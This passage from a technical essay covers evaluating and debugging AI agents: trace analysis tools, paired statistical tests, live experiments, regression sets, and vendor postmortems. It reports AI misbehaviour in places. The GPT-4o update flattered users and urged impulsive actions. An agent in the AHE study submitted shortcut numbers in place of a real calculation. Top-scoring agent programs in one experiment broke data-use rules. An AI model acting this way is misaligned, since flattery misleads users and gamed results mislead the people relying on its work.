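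On spreadsheets, the agent that saw neither traces nor reports averaged 78%, compared with 84% for the one with Insights Generator's reports. About 36 of the roughly 42 points gained over the unmodified harness therefore required no telemetry. The original harness was evidently easy for a good programmer to improve from the code alone.

Seeing only the code did have a drawback. In the first trial, the agent with only the code reached 80% in its first round, then changed the harness to fill in a best guess whenever it was unsure. Some of the correct answers were empty cells, and the score fell to 58%. In 12 of the 13 newly failed tasks, the harness had filled a cell that should have been blank. The drop showed up on the validation set, so the 80% version still counted, but a team without such a test might have released the worse one.

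The APEX-Agents results do not establish that a generated report is better than the traces it summarises. Insights Generator has the highest score if we choose the round with the best test score, but raw traces lead by 11 tasks if we choose by validation score. Validation scores barely predicted test scores. The loop with Insights Generator also had more chances at a lucky score, because it ran for seven rounds while the one with raw traces ran for two. Each figure comes from a single trial.

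Spending more on the analysis did not reliably help either. With a limit of $10, $25 or $50 a round, the best scores with Insights Generator's reports were 33, 34 and 34 tasks, all within the noise around the unmodified harness's 30.8. Only the unlimited version, at about $174 a round, reached 42. At $10 and $25, the budget ran out before the system started any investigators, so these reports contained only untested hypotheses.

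When the researchers removed the tool that has a model read each trace for a specific fact, the score fell to 19, well below that of the unmodified harness. Removing any other part lowered the score by two to four tasks, which could be due to chance. This is some evidence, again from one trial, that reading every trace matters to the method.

### Checking a generated report

A report with exact counts and dozens of citations looks trustworthy. Manglik and colleagues checked several parts of theirs:

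| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Cited traces exist in the collection | 951 of 951 on spreadsheets and exam questions |
| Quotes match the trace word for word | 62.0% on spreadsheets, 41.2% on exam questions |
| Counts that code can recompute from recorded labels | All correct |
| Cited traces fully support the finding, according to a model | About 82% of findings, across all the systems compared |

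Quotes that fail the word-for-word check may be fair paraphrases, but a reader who searches for one in the trace will not find it. The counts also need caution. In the earlier finding that 94 of 112 wrong runs used code with the wrong mathematical model, a script can confirm that 112 runs were wrong, but the figure of 94 is based on an AI model's judgement, which the word-for-word check does not cover.

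Ratings of whole reports are not much help in evaluating automated analysis. LLM judges preferred Insights Generator's reports to those from simple statistics and clustering in all 48 comparisons. But when the researchers deleted the unsupported findings from some reports, the judges preferred the uncut version in 13 of 16 comparisons, apparently because it had more findings. Human experts' ratings of individual findings were hardly more useful. Twelve experts rated 23 findings and barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10), and the average ratings for the two systems were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5.

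The engineers' spreadsheet scores differed far more than these ratings did. A team choosing an analysis tool would probably learn more by acting on a few findings and testing the result than by asking people whether the findings look good.

### Raw traces or summaries

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the value of detail more directly with *Meta-Harness*, an automated optimiser in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a harness to improve its score. The agent can open a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier version. In one text-classification experiment, the researchers limited what the agent could see and measured accuracy on the tasks used during the search.

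| What the agent could see | Median version | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and model-written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The summaries added almost nothing to the scores, while raw traces raised the median by about 15 points. The median version with traces was better than the best version without them. This strongly supports recording detail, at least where an automated reader can use it. However, the median is over versions of the harness, so it does not show how much results would vary across repeated searches. The section "Measuring whether a change helped" discusses whether such gains hold up on new tasks.

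The coding agent searched the folder and opened only selected files, because one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can take in at once. In a separate run on programming tasks, it opened a median of 82 files per round, of which 40% were traces and 41% were code.

That run also shows how old records can help separate causes. The agent's first two versions each combined a bug fix with new instructions in the prompt and scored 58.9% and 57.8%, down from 64.4%. The agent noticed that both versions shared the new instructions and blamed those. It then tested the bug fixes with the original prompt and scored 63.3%. This was an informal counterfactual test, and it depended on the records of both failures. After more failed attempts, the agent left the existing steps alone and added a description of the available software to the start of each run, which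 gave the best result up to that point.

These findings seem to conflict with *When Agentic Executions Fail* and with Zhu and Pu's tests, in which models sometimes did worse with fuller traces. The reason may be that the models in those two studies had to answer from a prepared view of one trace, while the agent in *Meta-Harness* could choose which parts to open, compare versions and test its explanation with a new run. If so, a team should keep the full trace but let the model search it, instead of pasting all of it into a prompt.

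### Volume, detail and the reader

Automated reading makes larger trace collections more useful for diagnosing rare failures. A collection of 250 traces, about the size used to test Insights Generator, would contain only one of the shop's wrong-order refunds on average. Under the system's instructions, investigators should not generalise from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison, and the shop would need about 5,000 runs to expect 20 wrong-order refunds. A model can read that many runs, which a person could not. Rare failures are therefore an exception to the weak conclusion that more runs help little, although neither Manglik and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues varied the number of traces to measure the benefit.

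The price is moderate. Insights Generator's reports with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $17 for 296 spreadsheet runs, $71 for 250 exam questions and $174 for 236 APEX-Agents runs, or roughly 6, 28 and 74 cents a trace. With GLM-5.3 Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, the reports cost $8, $18 and $19. Refund runs are short, so 6 cents is a reasonable guess for them. Analyzing all 50,000 would then cost about $2,900 a month, and analyzing a random 5,000 would cost about $290. Failures cost the shop about $15,000 a month, so the smaller analysis would pay for itself if it led to a repair that prevented just 2% of those losses for one month.

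Using an automated reader on every trace removes sampling error, but the reader still makes mistakes. As with the LLM judge described earlier, false flags can outnumber correct ones when a failure is rare. Reading ten times as many traces would then make the estimated failure rate look more precise, but it would be just as wrong.

A quick database query for orders with two accepted refunds would find every double refund without a model. Automated analysis is most useful for discovering that double refunds happen, after which ordinary code can count them. Wrong-order refunds are harder to count because somebody has to interpret what the customer meant. The manager should use labelled samples to correct the model's count of these, as for any LLM judge.

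A model is no better than a person at finding a cause that no span recorded. Before paying for a large analysis, a team could run it on a few hundred complete traces and have an engineer open the cited runs for each main finding. If the engineer often finds the evidence missing, the team should spend its money on richer traces first.

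## Measuring whether a change helped

Suppose the shop changes the refund agent's prompt so that it asks the customer which order they mean whenever a description fits two. To test the change, the engineers compare wrong-order refunds in the month before it with those in the month after. Noise can hide the effect (the sixth premise), but a worse problem is that other things besides the prompt also changed between the two months.

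In a normal month, 1,000 of the shop's 50,000 runs come from customers with two orders for the same product, and the agent refunds the wrong order in 180 of them. It makes another 20 such mistakes with other customers. Suppose a sale doubles the number of runs from customers with two orders to 2,000 just as the new prompt goes live. If the prompt halves the error rate in that group, the month's total is still 180 + 20, or 200. Engineers who compared only the monthly totals would wrongly conclude that the prompt had no effect.

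Ten times as many traces would only give them a more precise estimate of the same misleading difference. Recording the number of matching orders in each trace would help, because they could then compare error rates within the group (18% before, 9% after). But they can adjust only for differences they know about. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, point out that the build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time, even if a team fixes the model's name. The reviewers' criteria may also have drifted. Teams also tend to make changes after a bad month, when the next month would often have been better anyway.

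### The same tasks before and after

The simplest way to hold traffic constant is to run both versions on the same offline tasks. Say the shop has 200 tasks with known right answers. The old version passes 150 and the new one passes 158, a gain of 4 percentage points. The new version passes 14 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed. The other 180 have the same result both times, so they give no evidence about which version is better.

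If the change made no difference, each of those 20 tasks would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The *p*-value is then the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 in 20 coin tosses (the exact form of McNemar's test):

*p* = 2 × (ways to get 14 or more heads) / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

The same gain can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many tasks changed:

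| Fixed | Newly broken | Gain on 200 tasks | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 points | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 points | 0.12 |
| 30 | 22 | 4 points | 0.33 |

A team should report how many tasks a change fixed and how many it broke, not just the net gain. It would need about 490 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that fixes 7% of tasks and breaks 3%.

Without pairing, the comparison would need far more tasks. The standard error of the 4-point gain is 2.2 points when both versions run on the same tasks, and 4.2 points when each runs on its own 200. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for pairing, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which pairing was several times more powerful.

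### Repeated runs of each task

Some of those 20 tasks would probably have changed even if the shop had run the old version twice. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

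Small differences between runs grew quickly. In two runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. This led to different file searches, and only one run succeeded.

The number of runs a team needs depends on the standard deviation σ and the gain δ it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level:

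runs per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of the whole benchmark per version, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points and come from one run. In Jarmak's example, one configuration led another by 0.054, but that lead included an advantage of 0.300 on a single task, and nobody had repeated the runs.

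Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Repeated runs of a typical pairing varied more than the six pairings' averages did. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

Other agents are much more stable. The next table covers three sets of five identical runs, from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), *AgentLens* (2026) and *cua-speedrun* (2026).

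| Source | Tasks | Passed every time | Never passed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 87 | 12 | 63 | 12 |
| *AgentLens* (coding) | 32 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| *cua-speedrun* (computer use) | 50 | 42 | 6 | 2 |

A team can't take its noise estimate from a published benchmark, because the share of mixed tasks ranges from 4% to 50%. Running the unchanged agent five times on the team's own tasks would give a usable estimate and show which tasks are unstable.

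### Standard errors when runs are related

Repeating a task does not provide a new task. For *N* tasks with *k* runs each, the standard error of the average score is:

standard error = √((variance between tasks + variance within tasks / *k*) / *N*)

For one model, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task. On 87 tasks, the standard error is 4.6 points with one run per task and 4.2 points with five. Repeating runs barely helps predict performance on new tasks, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

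Repeated runs help much more when comparing two versions. If a change affects all tasks about equally, the variance between tasks cancels, and five runs cut the standard error of the difference from 3.0 points to 1.4. Real changes help some tasks more than others, so the reduction will be somewhat smaller.

Treating the 435 runs as 435 independent tasks would give a standard error of 2.1 points for the average score, half the correct value. Clustered standard errors avoid this mistake by treating each task's runs as one group. The shop also needs them if it writes 200 tasks as five variants of each of 40 customer requests, because an agent that fails one variant will often fail the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

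### Random assignment of live traffic

Offline testing can show that a new version does better on the test tasks, but customers may ask for other things. A live experiment assigns each customer at random to the old or new version over the same period. A sale or a model update then affects both groups alike, so apart from the new version itself, chance is the main remaining explanation for a difference between them.

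The cost is the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the 5% level:

runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For a fall from 4% to 3%, this gives about 5,300 runs per group. The shop would have enough traffic in under a week, but reading 10,600 traces at five minutes each would take almost 900 hours. With the LLM judge described earlier (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity), the flagged rate would fall only from 8% to 7.25%. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 19,700 runs per group, or 24 days of traffic. The judge's errors must also be equally common in both groups. The shop can check this by having people label a sample from each group without knowing which version produced each trace.

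More traces do help here, because noise shrinks as the groups grow. A better record can help even more. Suppose the shop records the number of matching orders and runs the experiment only on customers with two matching orders. It then needs about 220 runs per group to detect a fall in wrong-order refunds from 18% to 9%. Across all traffic, the same improvement is a fall from 0.4% to 0.22%, which takes about 15,000 runs per group to detect. The narrower experiment saves only a few days, because such customers are rare, but people could grade all of its runs in about 37 hours.

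Live experiments of this kind are now reaching monitoring tools. In November 2026, InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported that Datadog was adding Online Experiments, which compare versions of an agent on real production traffic. Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, in *From traces to experiments*, set out the company's recommended procedure:

1. Find a group of runs with poor results.
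2. Write a hypothesis that names the change, the group, the main measure and the measures that must not get worse.
3. Test the new version offline, several times, on the same data as the old one.
4. Split live traffic, keeping each customer on one version, and stop at a point fixed in advance.
5. Keep scoring a sample of live runs after release, and add new failures to the test data.

This is sound advice, though the article also advertises a product that does all five. If each customer stays on one version, the shop has to cluster its standard errors by customer. Stopping at a fixed point matters because repeated checks create more chances for a false result. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a useless change would look significant at some point about 14% of the time. Datadog shows experiment results in real time, which helps a team catch a harmful change but makes early stopping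 tempting.

The choice of measure also matters. According to Datadog, GitHub judges versions of its coding assistant mainly by whether users keep the suggested code, because people sometimes accept a suggestion and then immediately delete it. The refund shop could similarly check whether a customer contacts it again about the same order, though this would miss the same cases that complaints miss.

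Teams could skip the live experiment if offline gains reliably predicted live ones. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) argues that this can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop holding. Noise also makes the relationship hard to measure. In an example from Schultzberg's employer, Spotify, offline scores appear to explain 24% of the variation in live results when the true figure is 60%. A team could therefore discard a good offline test because its live experiments were too small.

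### Testing many changes on the same tasks

If the shop tests 20 useless prompts at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. Holm's correction compares the smallest of the 20 *p*-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison, including those that a user might prefer not to report.

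Picking the version with the highest score causes a similar problem, even without a significance test. If 20 versions are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will look about 2.8 points better than average. Further tuning on the same tasks increases the overstatement because the team starts to fit the quirks of those tasks. Held-out tasks give a fair estimate if the team does not keep using them to choose versions.

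Gains can also shrink because the world changes. The programs from Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment kept only a third of their improvement when tested on flights from the following year.

### Writing the prediction down

A team can learn more from a test if it says beforehand which tasks a change should affect. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, automated this practice in a system called AHE. In each round:

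1. A coding agent attempts all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, twice each.
2. A second agent reads the traces and explains each task's successes and failures.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For every edit it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
4. After the next round, the software compares these predictions with the results and can reverse an edit that didn't work.

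In the table, precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted.

| Predicted change | Precision | Recall | Precision of random guesses | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fixed | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Task broken | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 5.4% |

The agent predicted half of the fixes but only 5 of 45 breaks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent can explain why an edit should help but not what the edit will harm. This is a good reason to rerun every task after a change, not just the ones it is meant to fix.

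The fivefold advantage over guessing in predicting fixes is partly due to a weak baseline. The random figures match guesses drawn from all 89 tasks, but an edit can only fix a task that was failing at least some of the time. If there were about 30 such tasks each round, random guesses among them would be right about 19% of the time. Some tasks also changed by chance, and no reader of traces could have predicted those changes.

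After ten rounds, the best harness scored 77.0%, up from 69.7%, on the same 89 tasks that AHE had used to tune it. Part of that gain will be luck, because the score is the best of ten rounds. On a separate coding benchmark of 500 tasks, the score rose from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two tasks, which is well within noise. When Lin and colleagues used the harness with other models and reasoning settings on the original 89 tasks, it raised scores by 2.3 to 10.1 points. The harness therefore seems to contain real improvements for those tasks, but there is little evidence that they make the agent better at others.

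Evidence for an individual repair can still be convincing. On one task that asked for a statistical analysis, the agent kept stopping the real calculation early and submitting numbers from a shortcut. It failed all ten attempts in rounds 1 to 5. AHE then added warnings about such shortcuts and protection for finished files, and the agent passed all ten attempts in rounds 6 to 10. Such a complete reversal would almost never happen by chance, even with 89 tasks to choose from. But AHE made both edits at once, so we can't tell from the scores alone which one was necessary.

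The gains from separate edits don't simply add up either. Tested separately, the new memory, tools and control code raised the score by 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, a total of 11.1, but the full harness raised it by only 7.3. Some of that gap may be noise, but a team should test the combination it plans to release.

### What harness gains consist of

A higher score can mean that an agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already do, or that it can do new ones. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. They distinguish the two with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@*k* approaches the share of tasks the agent can ever do.

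They used *Meta-Harness*, the optimiser described in the previous section, to improve several harnesses, then tested them on new tasks. On 100 tasks from LawBench, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, the results were:

| Harness | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% | 53% |
| Optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
| Original, with a larger model | 28.0% | 60% |

The optimised harness more than doubled the success rate, but the number of tasks the agent could solve in 64 attempts rose by only three, with seven gained and four lost. Tasks the agent could solve with both harnesses accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so most of the gain came from eliciting abilities the agent already had.

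Expansion happens when a harness changes what information reaches the model. On one question about a film's producer, the original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness searched for the linking item it had just identified, which the question did not name directly. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

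Whether the gains hold up on new tasks depends on how similar those tasks are to the old ones. The LawBench gain came from tasks that were new to the optimiser but of the same type. When Kim and colleagues moved the text-classification harness to three other datasets, it had small advantages at pass@1 on two, but fell 6 to 11 points below the original at pass@64 on all three. One cause, visible in the code, was that the harness chose a prompt that allowed several labels, which suited legal cases with several charges but not bank queries that needed exactly one.

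Elicitation, which gets an agent to succeed more often at something it can already do, is valuable to the refund shop because a customer usually gets one attempt. Distinguishing it from adding a new ability is more useful for choosing the next repair. If the agent picks the right kettle in 40% of attempts, clearer instructions may raise that figure. If it never picks the right one in 64 attempts, the engineers should check whether it has the information it needs, such as the delivery date.

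### Regression sets

A regression set is a collection of tasks that the agent should keep passing after every change. The shop can build one from confirmed failures. The kettle run would become a test with two kettle orders, an ambiguous message and a written rule that the agent must ask before refunding either. (Virani and colleagues use the term differently, for a sample that mirrors normal traffic, and call a set with extra hard cases a coverage set.)

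These tests catch fixes that damage something else. Datadog needed one to check whether making its investigation agent better at diagnosing delays in Kafka, a messaging system, had made it worse at investigating problems in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The company splits its test cases into categories like these because an overall average could hide a decline in one of them.

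One run per test is often not enough. If a change makes a test fail 30% of the time, a single run misses the problem 70% of the time and five runs miss it 17% of the time. False alarms are common too. With 50 tests that each pass 98% of the time, an unchanged agent will fail at least one test in 64% of releases. The shop should rerun any failed test several times on both the old and new versions before blocking a release.

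Testing the old version also matters because failed runs sometimes succeed on a re-run with nothing changed, so scores on a set built from failures will tend to improve anyway. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, recorded failures tended to score higher on repeats and recorded passes lower. If the shop compared the new prompt's results with the original failures, it would credit the new prompt with this improvement.

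Regression sets become less informative as the agent passes more of their tests. A set on which every version scores 100% can still reveal new damage, but it can't show which of two good versions is better. The right answers may also change, for example if the shop decides to refund the cheaper order automatically. A set of last year's failures has no tests for a product launched this month. The shop should date each test, remove those that no longer match its policy, and regularly add cases from fresh random samples as well as from complaints.

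### What a team with little traffic can conclude

A team with 1,000 runs a month would need more than ten months to detect a drop in its failure rate from 4% to 3%, even if every run were graded correctly. By then it would probably have changed the agent several times. Live experiments are therefore impractical for such a team when the improvement is small.

A month of traffic is about enough to confirm a very effective repair or notice a serious mistake. Detecting a fall from 4% to 1% takes roughly 420 runs per group, and detecting a rise from 4% to 8% takes about 550. Paired offline tests need no live traffic. The team can write 40 requests from customers with two similar orders, then run both versions of the agent several times on each to see whether the new one handles them correctly.

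A small team also doesn't need statistical significance for every decision. If it started out considering every split between fixes and breaks equally likely, then 14 fixed tasks and 6 broken ones would leave about a 96% chance that the change fixes more tasks than it breaks. That is enough reason to keep a low-effort, reversible change, provided none of the six breaks is serious. The team should still record the benefit as unconfirmed so nobody later treats it as established.

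When software can score work before anyone uses it, a few attempts may be enough to get a better result. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, keeping the best of three programs reliably beat taking the first, although three runs were too few to rank the agents. They first had to reject programs that broke the rules on using data, because the seven highest scores came from programs that did this.

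Some repairs can be checked with hardly any statistics. If the payment system itself rejects a second refund on the same order, the agent cannot issue one, however it responds to its prompt. The shop can confirm that with a few direct tests of the payment system.

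## Published incident reports from deployed AI services

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and planted faults, and real services may fail differently. The best public evidence about real services comes from postmortems, which are companies' reports on what went wrong in an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several about drops in the quality of their models' answers. These drops were mostly silent failures, because the services kept answering.

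Monitoring works much better for failures that raise errors than for quality problems. Requests to several of Anthropic's models began failing at 04:50 UTC on 24 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), the company was investigating by 05:06 and had identified the cause by 05:27. The quality problems described below took from two days to several months to recognise or explain.

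### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, the company's family of language models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
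| Word selection | 25–26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

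Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from normal variation in feedback until they became more frequent late in the month. It fixed the routing 30 days after the fault began. According to its status record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced two of the faults on 9 September and said on 12 September that it had identified the root causes.

The word-selection fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem, but a second, deeper bug remained. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

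Anthropic's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early routing fault would have been hard to detect even without these recoveries. On a benchmark with one request per task, a fault in 0.8% of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points. With the typical noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured in coding agents, a team would need to run the whole benchmark about 55 times on each version to detect a drop of that size. The test requests would also have to pass through the faulty router. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier evaluations did not always run there.

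Engineers also could not read many of the conversations they needed, because Anthropic's privacy controls limit access to users' conversations, particularly those that users have not reported. This limit is separate from the shortage of reading time in the first premise. Recording more conversations would not have given engineers permission to read them.

Finally, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routing change. Attaching the server group and software version to every complaint would probably have exposed the link without anyone having to read a conversation. This is a case for more telemetry if Anthropic was not already storing those fields; otherwise, it had the data but nobody had made the comparison.

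Misleading tests delayed detection, and diagnosis took longer because data went unread or unconnected. Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, tests for unexpected characters, and better tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

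- Offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour.
- In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage patterns.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.
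- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The main obstacle to diagnosis was the lack of a standard for judging this kind of failure, which also made the live experiment misleading. Random assignment can show that a new version caused higher ratings, but not that higher ratings mean better answers. People often like agreement and flattery, so a larger experiment would have had the same problem.

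The training made this worse. The update had added users' thumbs ratings as a reward signal, so the experiment partly evaluated the model on something it had just been trained to increase. Grading a sample of the test conversations for sycophancy would have been a useful check, and it would have required a new measure but not necessarily any new recording.

Live traffic revealed the problem after the release. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday. Having more users evidently helped, presumably because some of them could describe a problem that thumbs ratings did not capture.

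OpenAI believes the sycophancy arose because several changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept it in check. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since OpenAI does not report retraining the model without each change in turn. Rolling back the whole update fixed the problem but did not show which part had caused it.

OpenAI now plans to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if the A/B tests look good.

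### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic received more complaints in spring 2026, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness and product settings.

| Change | In effect | Problem | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
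| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn | Passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic's tests of the effort setting accurately showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but the company misjudged whether users would accept that in exchange for speed. It again lacked a standard for judging the results. Most users kept the medium setting after Anthropic made it easier to change, so someone looking only at usage data might have wrongly concluded that they were satisfied.

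The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning is a better case for telemetry. The agent kept working, but with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's staff struggled to reproduce the bug because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

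A trace containing the full input to each model call would have shown the reasoning disappearing. Such inputs helped a great deal in Chen and colleagues' TraceElephant experiment. The bug also stopped the service from reusing work it had saved from earlier requests, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of one simple metric, how often resumed sessions could reuse saved work, would probably have pointed to the fault without revealing any conversation.

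Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the other relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to submit, and Anthropic does not report how often Opus 4.7 would flag harmless changes.

A test that was too narrow limited the diagnosis of the instruction about shorter messages. The instruction told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single drop of that size among several evaluations could be noise, and the report gives no error bars, though the same drop in two models makes it more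 credible. Reversing the instruction was easy, so Anthropic had little reason to wait for stronger evidence.

As in 2025, the problems overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline with no particular cause. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because people used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples online. Its internal use and evaluations had at first reproduced none of them. The improvements promised in 2025 mainly concerned the servers, and the new faults were elsewhere, so they do not show that those improvements failed.

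### Recorded data that helped find causes

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began putting goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Researchers counted the word only because a colleague had noticed a few goblins and asked them to include it in a check of verbal habits. They read the results, but the level did not seem alarming. They had the data, but again lacked a standard for judging when it showed a problem.

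The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the researchers broke down production traffic by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 27 times as common in Nerdy responses as overall.

That led the researchers to the reward signal used to train the Nerdy personality. They compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets the signal tended to score the answers with creature words higher. The habit had then spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, probably through later training on the model's own outputs. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

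This diagnosis depended on the personality field in the telemetry. Without that field, the researchers would have seen the total rise with no obvious origin. The number of recorded responses also mattered, because a word that appears in only 2.5% of responses is hard to count in a small sample.

Users complained that Codex had become worse around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but neither OpenAI's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes how the Codex team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

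The team also trained models to predict whether users would stay, based on details such as software version, operating system and hardware. The results gave some support to separate tests in which older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed that hardware. The team also found a bug that made the agent switch languages mid-answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an engineer would have to read at least about 1,200 random sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the bug.

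The Codex team's records had not linked complaints to hardware, which limited diagnosis, and recording that link helped. But the team found no single large cause. It attributed the complaints to several small faults and to changes in how people used the product, without measuring how much each contributed.

### Faults without a postmortem

The Codex investigation also missed a fault that OpenAI had shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (2026), by an outside developer known as johnzfitch, describes the fault. When Codex started, it deleted settings that tell other programs where to find their software libraries. Programs that Codex launched could then fall back to much slower methods without reporting an error. In one test, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.239.

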